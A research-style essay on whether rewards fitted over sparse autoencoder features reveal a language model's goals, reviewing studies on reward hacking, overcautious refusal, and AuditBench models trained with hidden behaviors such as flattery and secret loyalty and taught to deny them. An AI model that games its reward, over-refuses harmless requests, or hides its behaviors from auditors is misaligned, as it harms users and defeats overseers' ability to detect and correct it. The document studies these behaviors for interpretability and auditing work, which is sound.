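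Fitting a linear reward to the same data using the raw activations can distinguish the two. If the network represents refusal as a direction, the raw fit explains nearly all of the variation, and the gap is the difference between that and 44%. A raw fit has thousands of free weights, so the two fits have to be compared on held-out data. The comparison should also use data from other contexts, since the loss in Smith and colleagues' experiment was about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on shifted data. This comparison can show that a concept is missing but not which one, and it can't detect a concept that never varies in the data.

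## Rewards that researchers have fitted over dictionary features

Since 2025, several groups have used sparse autoencoders to describe real rewards, mostly models of people's preferences among a language model's responses. Most of them trained a single dictionary and checked whether the total reward was accurate. The total can be accurate under many dictionaries, so this check provides little evidence about the list of features. A few of their experiments do provide evidence about the list, including two cases where the researchers changed the size of the dictionary and fitted the reward again.

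### Recovering a known reward

Beigi and colleagues tested how well their method, IR³, reconstructs a reward from a language model's responses in cases where they knew the reward. They took five existing reward models, which score responses roughly as a human judge would, and treated each in turn as the true reward behind a trained version of Llama 2 7B. They then tried to recover it from the responses alone, by default with 50,000 examples and four responses from the original model for each response from the trained model.

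The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards, which is 1 if both put all responses in the same order, was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 in every case, but only one of the five cases in its results table reaches that. The two rewards ranked the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues also trained a new copy of the original model on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 chose the new model's responses over those of the model trained on the true reward 46% to 49% of the time, which is close to half.

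These results support a claim about reward values, at least on responses like those in the tests. They all concern the scoring network's total reward, so they would be the same with any dictionary or none.

However, the SAE also splits the reconstruction's errors into features, and nothing in the scorecard marks those features as errors. The ordinary correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.86 to 0.91, so 17% to 26% of the variation in the reconstructed reward has no linear relation to the true one. Beigi and colleagues repeated each reconstruction with three random seeds and found that the correlation with the true reward varied very little. But two reconstructions that each correlate at 0.89 with the true reward correlate at only about 0.79 with each other if their errors are independent. A feature that describes an error in one reconstruction might therefore have no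 counterpart in the next, even with a perfect SAE.

### Features flagged for reward hacking

The SAE's job in IR³ is to find features responsible for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An example is padding answers because the reward favors long ones. Beigi and colleagues assume that an auditor already has a small set of hacked responses, perhaps 100 to 500. For each feature, they compute its average contribution to the reward on these responses, $\bar{H}_i$, and compare it with the feature's mean contribution $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary responses:

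$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flag a feature if it raises the reward on the hacked responses and $H_i$ is above 2. This gave 22 features for a model that had learned to write at length and 19 for a model that had become too cautious. GPT-4o described each feature, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions. Of the 22, eight were about wordy elaboration, six about restating things, five about needless caveats and three about padding with lists. Of the 19, seven were about refusal templates, seven about hedging and five about safety phrases.

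Eight features for wordy elaboration look like the result of feature splitting, so the number 22 probably reflects the size of the dictionary as well as the reward. Beigi and colleagues don't give that size or the number of features active per response. The four groups may be more robust than the 22 features, but this is a guess until someone repeats the analysis with another dictionary.

Splitting a feature can keep it from reaching the threshold. Suppose one feature detects needless caveats and adds 1 to the reward when active, and that it is active on 10% of ordinary responses and on every hacked one. On ordinary responses its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so its index is (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and it gets flagged. Now suppose a larger dictionary splits it into four features, for medical caveats, legal caveats and so on, each active on 2.5% of ordinary responses and a quarter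 of the hacked ones. Each has an index of (0.25 − 0.025)/0.156, or about 1.4, and none gets flagged. The "clean" reward that remains after removing the flagged features would still favor caveats. In general, splitting a fairly rare feature into *m* equal parts divides its index by about √*m*.

The paper's appendix describes a different criterion, a permutation test that compares the index with its value on random sets of ordinary responses. With a few hundred hacked responses, this test would almost certainly catch all four narrow features. The list of features blamed for the hacking therefore depends much less on the dictionary under the test than under the threshold. Beigi and colleagues present the test as support for the threshold. It guards against an unlucky choice of examples, but it holds the dictionary fixed, so it can't show whether another dictionary would lead to the same list.

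To check the flagged features, Beigi and colleagues added up their contributions and used the sum to detect hacked responses. They tested it on the two models above and on a third that had exploited flaws in an imperfect copy of a known reward:

| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | The exploited reward itself | Simple rule, such as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an imperfect copy of a reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
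| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The numbers are AUCs. The flagged features clearly do best, but they had an advantage because the researchers picked them using labeled hacked responses. Beigi and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on the same labels and the scoring network's raw activations, which would be a fairer comparison, especially since such classifiers have usually matched or beaten SAE features elsewhere.

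The researchers also repaired the models, most successfully by retraining the overcautious model on a reward that subtracts the flagged contributions. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and correct refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the flagged features must have captured much of what caused the excess refusals. But a repair can succeed with many different sets of features, so this doesn't show that these 19 features are the right way to divide up the cause, or that a second dictionary would lead to an equally good repair.

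Beigi and colleagues ran ablation experiments that changed one design choice at a time, but none changed the dictionary. They varied the number of comparison responses from 1 to 16, the number of examples from 5,000 to 100,000, and the size of the scoring network from 24 to 210 million parameters. The correlation with the true reward rose from 0.79 to 0.89 as the examples increased to 50,000, then stopped rising. They also built the scoring network on three language models and got correlations of 0.88 to 0.89.

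In that last experiment, three networks with different activations recovered nearly the same reward. Training an SAE on each would have shown whether the same hacking features appeared in all three. The SAE describes the scoring network and not the model under audit, so if only one scoring network had a "safety phrases" feature, it would be hard to call that feature part of the audited model's goal. The extra term in the SAE's loss doesn't guarantee matching features, because two quite different dictionaries can both satisfy it.

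### One reward over dictionaries of several sizes

Zhang and colleagues fit a reward directly over dictionary features, so changing the dictionary could affect even the total reward. Their main model, SARM-4B, is based on Llama 3 8B and has a dictionary of 65,536 features. They learned the features' weights from about 80,000 pairs of responses. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward picks the better response, SARM-4B scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 72.5 for the best open reward model they tested. Limiting the reward to dictionary features evidently didn't reduce its accuracy.

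In an appendix, they fitted the reward again with five dictionary sizes on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The benchmark's overall score is the average over six categories, three of which appear here:

| Features in the dictionary | Overall | Factual accuracy | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 63.0 | 59.4 | 87.1 | 52.0 |
| 36,864 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 86.1 | 51.8 |
| 49,152 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 84.9 | 56.0 |
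| 73,728 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 87.6 | 54.8 |
| 98,304 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 85.6 | 56.2 |

The last row is suspect because it almost exactly matches a row in the same appendix for an SAE on a different layer. One of the two may be a copying error.

The overall score is stable, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but scores in individual categories vary with the dictionary. The dictionaries with 36,864 and 49,152 features have almost the same overall score, but the first is 4.6 points better on factual accuracy and the second is 4.2 points better on ties, a category of questions with several equally good answers. The two rewards must therefore rank some responses differently. Category scores also changed when they kept the dictionary size fixed and varied the number of active features. Going from 96 to 196 active features moved the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.4, but the score for staying on topic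 fell from 86.3 to 80.0 and the score for ties rose from 51.2 to 58.2.

This may mean that the fitted goal changes with the dictionary even at the level of reward values, but the appendix gives only one result per setting. Different training seeds might also shift individual categories by several points, and we can't separate the two explanations without repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the weights, so we don't know whether a feature for ethical advice, for example, kept its weight as the dictionary grew. The choice of layer mattered far more than dictionary size. The overall score was 36.2 with an SAE on layer 7, 53.6 on layer 10 and 62.5 on layer 14.

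This appendix is the closest thing to a direct test. A search of preprints found no 2026 study that fits one reward over several dictionaries and compares the feature weights, though the search may have missed one.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a related method to describe the preferences in seven collections of human judgments, so the "goal" is that of the people who judged, not of a network. They train their SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning, instead of a language model's activations. The input for each pair of responses is the difference between their embeddings. A feature is positive if the first response has more of some quality and negative if the second does. A typical dictionary has 32 features, with about four active per pair. The researchers then estimate each feature's effect on the judge's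 choice by logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry model with an added term for length.

Movva and colleagues tried dictionaries of 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. Dictionaries larger than 32 didn't predict people's choices any better, but they gave longer lists of features. On the Community Alignment dataset, a dictionary of 32 gave 24 distinct features and a dictionary of 128 gave 72. An analyst could therefore report either 24 or 72 distinct qualities on which the responses differ, and prediction accuracy would give no reason to choose between them. Movva and colleagues call the choice of size a judgment call, and they settled on 32 because the larger dictionaries contained more redundant features.

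On average, predictions from the features had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features captured 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over chance and 67% of the reward model's. So most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from the embeddings, and a smaller part comes from the SAE.

### Another seed, another embedding

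Of these groups, Movva and colleagues made the clearest attempt to test whether the features recur. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless responses, and matched each feature in one run to the feature in the other with the most similar description. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a close analogue, and print five matched pairs. They repeated the comparison with a different embedding model and again print five pairs.

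Matching features by their descriptions is a loose test, because a language model wrote the descriptions from a handful of examples, and two features with similar descriptions can respond to different pairs. With 32 features, many of them about refusals, almost any refusal feature will have a match. For example, one run's feature for refusing to help with wrongdoing in general is matched with a feature for refusing to advise on violence or murder. A reward that depends on the second feature is narrower than one that depends on the first.

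One of the pairs from the change of embedding is more worrying. It matches a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with a feature for brief answers that lack specific information. Judges in this dataset tended to reject both evasive responses and those that went along with violent or illegal requests, so the first feature would probably have a positive weight and the second a negative one. Movva and colleagues didn't compare the weights of matched features. Replacing one feature with its match could therefore change the sign of an entry in the fitted goal, even though the pair counts as evidence of robustness.

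Another part of their study suggests a way around the problem. Each dataset has its own SAE, so the features of two datasets aren't directly comparable. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge which response in each pair better fitted a set of written descriptions, such as "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice", for 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then used these judgments to estimate how each quality affected a response's chance of winning. Flippant jokes raised that chance on Reddit and on the chatbot-ranking site LMArena, and lowered it in HH-RLHF.

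Once a quality is written as a sentence, its effect no longer depends on a decoder direction or on which examples another feature has absorbed. The dictionary still influences which sentences get on the list, but a second analyst with a different dictionary could test the same sentences and get comparable numbers. The method requires qualities that a judge can see in the text, so it wouldn't work for a feature that matters inside a network but has no visible sign in its responses.

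### When the network adapts to the dictionary

Zhang and colleagues tested what their dictionary contributes by replacing its trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size. The benchmark score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, which they take as confirmation that the reward depends on the structure the SAE found. But 68.4 is still higher than the scores of two established reward models in the same comparison, so a reward can evidently do fairly well over thousands of randomly initialized features.

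A likely reason is that the layers below the dictionary keep training on the preference data. If the dictionary's features suit the reward poorly, these layers can change the activations to improve the fit. SARM is therefore a new reward model and a poor test of Llama 3's existing values. Its weights are correct by construction, but the features may mean something different once the activations beneath them have changed. The researchers sensibly label the features after training, using examples from the finished model.

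Zhang and colleagues' training recipe may also work like a prior. With 80,000 pairs, batches of 512 and three passes through the data, training takes about 470 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000004. They trained the SAE with the Adam optimizer. If they also used Adam here, each weight could move by roughly the learning rate at each step, or about 0.002 in all. The ten weights they print have sizes between 0.00035 and 0.00089. Such a limit would keep every weight close to its starting value, as a penalty on change would. A concept with several features active at once could then gain more total weight than a concept with one, so the same recipe could emphasize different concepts with a different dictionary.

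### Letting the reward shape the dictionary

A general-purpose dictionary may have no features for what a reward depends on. Several groups therefore adapt the dictionary to the reward or the preference data, as Beigi and colleagues do with their extra loss term. Zhang and colleagues trained their SAE only on the last token of each sentence, hoping for features that describe whole statements. Training it on all tokens instead lowered the benchmark score from 73.6 to 71.5, and the score for ties from 79.6 to 72.5.

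Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used a reward to select an SAE's training text in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They started from a public collection of attempts at reasoning problems that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They took 1,000 attempts with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts. The loss doesn't include the reward, and they didn't fit feature weights. They tested only whether the features separate good attempts from bad.

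The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when every point lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and is near 0 when the groups overlap. The score over all the features was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually distinguished the two groups and compressed them with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map. They also ran the same texts through a public SAE trained on ordinary text. The score over all of that SAE's features was 0.01, and none of the features passed the selection threshold. The 50 that differed most between the groups scored only 0.02 after the same compression.

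With one dictionary, Llama 3.1 appears to have a cluster of features for good reasoning, and with another it appears to have none. Nagilla and colleagues accept neither reading. They attribute the 0.79 to fitting, because they selected features for separating these 2,000 texts and then measured the separation on the same texts. That SAE was also trained for only 500 steps with batches of 16, whereas the SAEs in the retraining experiments were trained on around a billion tokens. The 0.01 calls for caution too, because a silhouette score measures whether the groups form clumps, and a classifier can often separate groups that don't. The total activity of the public SAE's features separated the two groups slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.61.

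Much of what the features seemed to show about reasoning was whether the model had finished its answer. A classifier that used only word frequencies told good attempts from bad with an AUC of 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Three superficial cues, namely the length of the attempt, whether it had finished its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box, reached about 0.70, although this figure varied widely between splits of the data. Of the good attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

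An auditor who fitted a reward over these features might report a preference for sound mathematical argument when the data show a preference for complete solutions. Retraining the dictionary with a new seed wouldn't expose the mistake, because every dictionary trained on these texts would learn from the same mixture. Nagilla and colleagues ran everything once and say that their comparison doesn't separate two explanations, because the public SAE's training text was neither selected using a reward nor the same kind of text as theirs. An SAE trained on a random sample of attempts would separate the two explanations.

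Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an SAE on a reward model's own activations, first with general text and then with safety data. They scored each of its 16,384 features by comparing its total activity on preferred responses, $h_i^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant *C* keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. To score a pair of responses, they added up the activity of the features that favor preferred responses and subtracted the activity of the others. This score is in effect a small reward whose weights are all +1 or −1. When they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model on the altered data, the new model was much worse at judging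 safety but hardly worse at judging ordinary chat.

This shows that the 32 features pick out pairs that matter for safety. It doesn't show that the reward model relies on these features, because the scores are based on the features' activity, not their effect on the reward. Features for "refusal" and for "words common in refusals" would have similar scores. The safety data also helped to shape the dictionary, so finding safety features in it is weaker evidence about the reward model than finding them in a general dictionary would be. The other methods for adapting a dictionary have the same trade-off, because they make the relevant features more likely to exist and therefore less surprising to find.

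### What a reader takes from a weight

Even if the weights are accurate and the dictionary is good, a reader still has to interpret the feature names. The features with negative weights that Zhang and colleagues print include ones about derogatory and illegal content, harmful advice, violence and crime, instructions for illegal acts, and the risks of illegal activity. These five have weights from −0.00055 to −0.00089. They could reflect one dislike of harmful advice that the dictionary has split into five features, or five separate dislikes, and a reader can't tell which from the list. A feature labeled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of the three examples printed for it is a polite offer to answer further questions.

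*SparseRM* (2025) fits a reward over a small number of features selected from an existing dictionary. In one test of whether answers to tricky questions are true, it finds four of the ten most prominent features to be directly about judging correctness. Their labels are "concluding or summarizing statements", "negation or disagreement", "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". Only the last fits that description. The others might help predict which answers are true, but a reader who didn't already know the conclusion would not see a concern for truth in a feature for summaries.

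Movva and colleagues found that in the Community Alignment dataset, a response that emphasizes sustainability has a 34-point lower chance of winning. The judges probably disliked irrelevance rather than concern for the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning, and the examples show that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The dictionary does have a feature for direct, on-topic responses, which raises the chance of winning by 36 points. But Movva and colleagues estimate each feature's effect separately, controlling only for length, so the figure for sustainability can still include the effect of irrelevance. They warn that a reward model trained on the data could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

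The problem can affect the sign of a feature's score as well as its name. Shi and colleagues' top-ranked feature has a score of 0.59, so by their formula it was more active on preferred responses. Yet GPT-4o describes it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. If the score is printed with its sign, the feature may respond to the topic of harm rather than to the promotion of it, since the topic comes up in careful refusals as well as in harmful answers.

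### Audits with a known answer

Two studies can check features against something other than the data that produced them. In one, by Movva and colleagues, some Community Alignment judges had explained their preferences in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether any of the four active features matched the judge's explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features track what people had in mind. It is weaker evidence for a particular list of features, because a broad feature and a narrower one could both match the same explanation, and the 33.3% rate for inactive features suggests that a match is fairly easy to get.

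In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors they had chosen, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit to its behavior. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

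The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the most effective additional tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for raw text and returned the target's continuations. Access to SAE features gave little benefit for any type of target model. Sam Marks, one of the researchers, had argued that people should judge SAEs by whether someone can use the features, and this experiment comes closer to that standard than a comparison of classifiers does.

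The audits didn't involve a fitted reward, and the SAE tool was limited. It showed the agent the most active features on 50 generic prompts, after removing positions where the features had no common theme. A secret loyalty that appears only in conversations about geopolitics might not activate anything on such prompts. The dictionary came from Goodfire and predates the altered models, so it may not have features for what the new training added. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that found good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise or didn't turn the evidence into a guess.

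Because of these limits, the result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The same limits would also affect a reward fitted over a public dictionary, because its weights can't describe behaviors that the dictionary has no features for or that the prompts never trigger. The 56 models are public, their behaviors are known, and there are public dictionaries for the underlying network, but Sheshadri and colleagues used the models to compare tools and didn't fit a reward to any of them.

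## What a fitted goal must survive to count as a fact about the network

Even when a fitted reward is accurate, whether its list of features describes the network depends partly on what counts as a feature. Researchers and philosophers hold at least four views on this, and a fitted goal must meet a different requirement under each.

### The analogy with coordinates

Two dictionaries could give different feature weights and still describe the same goal, just as two navigators who place their axes differently write down different coordinates for the same ship. The ship still has a position, and different weights don't by themselves show that the network has no goal.

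Rewriting a reward in terms of another dictionary's features is much like changing coordinates. The weight $w \cdot d_i$ is the component of *w* along one decoder direction, just as a coordinate is the component of a position along one axis. If the decoder directions span the whole activation space, the weights determine *w*, and *w* determines the weights for any other dictionary.

The analogy between feature weights and coordinates fails if the dictionary is incomplete. A list of weights without the error term leaves out information that no conversion can recover, just as latitude and longitude leave out an aircraft's altitude. Fitting over features with a sparse prior strains the analogy further. The prior favors weights of exactly zero, so the result depends on the dictionary, much as a ship's recorded position would depend on the grid if navigators moved it to the nearest grid line.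 A weight of −0.4 on "deception" also looks like a trait of the system, whereas nobody takes a longitude of 30 degrees for a trait of the ship.

A claim about a fitted goal should be called a fact about the network only if it still holds when the arbitrary choices in the fitting are made differently. Some parts of a fitted goal may depend on those choices, just as some coordinates on the Earth depend on convention. The planet's rotation fixes the equator, but an international conference chose the Greenwich meridian in 1884. Choosing another meridian would change the longitudes of two ships but not the distance between them. Passing this test isn't proof, because all the sparse autoencoder dictionaries may lack the same concept.

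### Better dictionaries will find the true units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hoped their method would be a step toward "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behavior such as deception. This assumes that a network has units of its own and that a good enough dictionary would list them.

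The best argument for this view starts from what sparse autoencoders have already found. Bricken and colleagues presented several of their features as an existence proof of units that have a specific causal function but don't correspond to neurons. If some such units exist, finding the rest may be a matter of engineering. Many of the known errors have known causes, such as too few active features per token, and Matryoshka SAEs have already reduced one such error, absorption. About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries recur in nearly every run, and the other half could fail to recur because the method is immature.

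Lewis Smith replied to this view in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. Examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature support the weak hypothesis, but no number of them would establish the strong one. A complete list of readable features also requires every direction to have one meaning that a person can understand. Smith's counterexample is a variable that counts the repetitions of a loop inside a program. It has a clear function but matches nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who studies the inputs that activate it would learn little.

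His other objection is that a system can follow a rule without storing it anywhere. A chess program may contain a representation of the board, but it still needs a way to determine how a knight moves on that inner board. If it looked up a stored rule, something would have to apply that rule, and if that step also used a stored rule, the same problem would recur. At some point the knowledge has to consist of the way the parts work together.

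In a discussion of the essay, Smith said that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that wide or well-tuned SAEs will converge on one set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Korznikov and colleagues have since supplied some evidence. One of their four SAE designs recovered 99.9% of a known list of features, which shows that convergence is possible when a true list exists, but nobody has seen it in a language model. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

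Features that recur across SAE training runs may be true units of the network, but recurrence isn't enough to show that they are. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods such as SAEs are likely to find features of the activations rather than of the model. That is, a feature can help summarize a layer's statistics even if the network's later computations don't use it. Every run would find such a feature, because every run summarizes the same statistics.

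### A dictionary is a tool for a task

Another view is that researchers should judge a dictionary only by whether it helps with the task, without requiring it to find true units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size by task, and Smith now thinks that SAEs are useful as an approximate tool for exploration. He distinguishes between looking for examples and giving guarantees. An auditor who wants to find one worrying behavior needs a dictionary that shows it, even if another dictionary would show it differently. To guarantee that no such behavior exists, the auditor would need a complete dictionary.

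Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, supports a similar tolerance on philosophical grounds. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning he thinks most things have several good explanations. Explaining a system by its algorithm may give better predictions, while explaining it by its goals may be easier to understand and give reasons for what the system did. By the same reasoning, a short list of broad features and a long list of narrow ones could both be good explanations.

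Someone still has to judge which dictionary suits the task, and the usual standard for fitted goals is accuracy, which can fail to single out one dictionary. Movva and colleagues could have reported 24 qualities or 72 with about the same accuracy. This view would allow a company to try five dictionaries on its own model, find that all five predict preferences equally well, and publish the one whose list doesn't mention flattery. The view is reasonable for exploration, but a goal reported on this basis should come with the dictionary's size, sparsity and training text, and with the goals found with the rejected dictionaries.

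### The stable unit is a region

A third view is that single features vary because they are different ways of dividing a larger structure that stays the same, such as Gerasimov and colleagues' reproducible subspaces or Bhalla and colleagues' curved shapes. A goal would then belong to the subspace or the curved region. That would explain how two dictionaries can give the same value for every response but use different names for almost everything, as in the clock example.

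But a region can be too large to be informative, like the one that GPT-2's unstable features share, and smaller ones are hard to find reliably. A region also has no name until someone describes which inputs fall into it or what happens when the activation moves through it. Apollo Research's objection also applies, since a region can organize the activations without affecting later layers. Bhalla and colleagues' interventions on curved shapes partly address this objection, but nobody has tried such interventions on a fitted reward.

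### A goal is a pattern in behavior

The three views so far involve looking for the goal's vocabulary inside the network. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a reason not to. He compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which can't be found by taking an object apart but are indispensable for predicting how it falls. A center of gravity counts as real, in his account, because it helps to represent real forces simply. The center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost is just as precisely defined, but it has no use. A feature weight is also precisely defined, but by Dennett's standard that is no reason to count it as real.

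His test for a real pattern is compression. Imagine a picture of 900 black and white dots that show five black bars, with some of the dots wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to describe the bars and list the wrong dots. If that message is shorter, the bars are a real pattern. If too many dots are wrong, the list makes the second message as long as the first, and the bars no longer count as a real pattern.

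The test works on fitted goals. Suppose a system has chosen between two responses 5,000 times, which takes 5,000 bits to record. A reward with 20 features from a dictionary of 65,536 predicts 85% of the choices. Naming each feature takes 16 bits and its weight perhaps 8, for a total of 480. Encoding which predictions are wrong takes about 0.61 bits per choice, or 3,050. Someone who already has the network and the dictionary can therefore recover the choices from about 3,530 bits instead of 5,000, so the goal is a real pattern. This total excludes the dictionary, which could hide information about the choices if it was trained on them. Dennett points out that one could similarly send any picture by giving it a one-letter name, but only because the list of names would contain the picture.

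A system may have a goal without representing it internally. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they aimed to maximize their reproductive fitness, although they don't represent this aim internally and it results from many separate habits. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search favored it, and the reasons may then not be represented in any single place. Chalmers agrees that a system can have goals without an architecture built around them, and counts even a thermostat as having a goal in a broad sense.

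The weakness of this view is that its test is easy to pass. A second dictionary may supply 20 other features that predict 85% of the choices, in which case both goals are real patterns. The two goals may also predict different choices in situations that haven't come up yet, as the blue triangle showed, and an auditor cares most about those situations. Chalmers reports that philosophers have gradually moved away from interpreting people by behavior alone and toward theories that also use the physical facts about them. Those facts are available for a neural network, and it would be odd to ignore them.

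If a goal is only a pattern in behavior, the SAE's dictionary is a set of variables for a regression, and it doesn't matter that they aren't unique. But then a weight on a "deception" feature doesn't support any claim about deception inside the network.

| View | What different dictionaries must agree on | What would count against the goal |
|---|---|---|
| True units | The same named features, with similar weights | The weighted features change with the seed, size or text |
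| Tool for a task | Reward values on the task, with the dictionary disclosed | Equally accurate dictionaries support different decisions |
| Region | The same subspace, and the same total contribution from each region | The fits depend on different directions |
| Pattern in behavior | Reward values, including on new kinds of input | Predictions fail or diverge on new inputs |

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

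All four views need some agreement on values, so the comparison of values has to be sound. Simply correlating two rewards can mislead, because behavior leaves some differences between rewards open. In Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, the starting point is EPIC, a measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. EPIC first removes reward shaping by putting each reward into a standard form:

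$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for random states and actions. Any two rewards that differ only by a potential have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shift and positive scale, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

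When a language model receives one reward per response, no state follows the response, so the standard form reduces to subtracting each prompt's average reward. Skipping this step can make a bad match look good. Suppose two fits share a large preference for certain prompts, with a variance of 9, and have unrelated preferences among the responses to each prompt, with a variance of 1. Their raw correlation is 0.9, which gives a distance of 0.22. After the subtraction, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. The distance of 0.71 is the right one, because a preference among prompts can't affect which response the system gives.

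The measure also depends on which situations the sample covers. EPIC's averages require rewards for most combinations of states and actions, which Nyanhongo and colleagues show can be unrealistic. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 transitions if an agent can jump anywhere, but fewer than 400 if it can only step to a neighboring square. Their own measure, SRRD, changes the averages to cope with sparse samples, and an earlier one, DARD, relies on transitions closer to those that are possible. Another family of measures, STARC, comes with bounds on regret, which is how much an agent loses by one reward's standard when it optimizes the other. Regret is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but STARC requires estimates of long-run value that take a lot of computation.

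A high correlation can also hide errors on rare events. Suppose a system's reward includes a penalty of five standard deviations for sabotage, which occurs in one response out of a thousand, and a fitted reward lacks the penalty but otherwise matches perfectly. The two rewards still correlate at 0.988. A summary over ordinary responses therefore can't replace a test set that contains the rare cases.

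### A procedure across dictionaries

With a measure of distance, researchers could test a fitted goal as follows. No published study has done all of this for one reward.

1. Train about ten dictionaries on the same layer. Four could differ only in their seed, three in their size and three in their training text, so that each kind of change has its own comparison. Fit the same reward over each, from the same preferences and with the same prior. Also refit one dictionary on resampled preferences, to see how much the goal changes from the data alone.
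2. Compare the reward values of every pair of fits, first on held-out responses like those used for fitting and then on a different kind of input. Subtract the prompt averages before computing the distance.
3. Compare the directions on which the fits depend. For a reward fitted over features, the effective direction at a given activation is the sum of $\omega_i e_i$ over the active features. Collect these directions over many inputs, find the ten that matter most for one fit, and measure how much of another fit's they capture. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, ten random directions would capture about 0.4%.
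4. Match the named features. A reward fitted over features uses the encoder, so the matched features should be active on the same text. Then compute how much of the weight falls on features that reappear with the same sign. Multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature's activation first, since one dictionary can halve the activations and double the weights.
5. Report what the dictionary misses, meaning the error term's share of the variance in a rewritten reward, or the share of a reward fitted to the raw activations that the features fail to explain on held-out data.
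6. Repeat the fit on an untrained network of the same shape. If it predicts preferences nearly as well, the features describe the text, and they say little about what the network learned.
7. Change the weighted features inside the network under study and check whether its behavior changes by the predicted amount.

The procedure also involves arbitrary choices, including the threshold for a match and the number of directions. Ten dictionaries of one design share that design's assumptions, so it would be better to include a second design if the budget allows.

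### What interventions can show

The last step in the procedure answers a question that the others leave open. Chalmers distinguishes two ways to decide what an internal state represents, by information (which inputs bring the state about) or by use (what the state does to later processing and behavior). Researchers name dictionary features mostly by information, from the texts that activate them, but a claim about a goal is a claim about use.

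A concept can be active without being a goal. As Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Templeton and colleagues' "sycophancy" feature may reflect a habit of the model, which can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. Chalmers finds no clear evidence in published work that SAEs identify attitudes such as goals.

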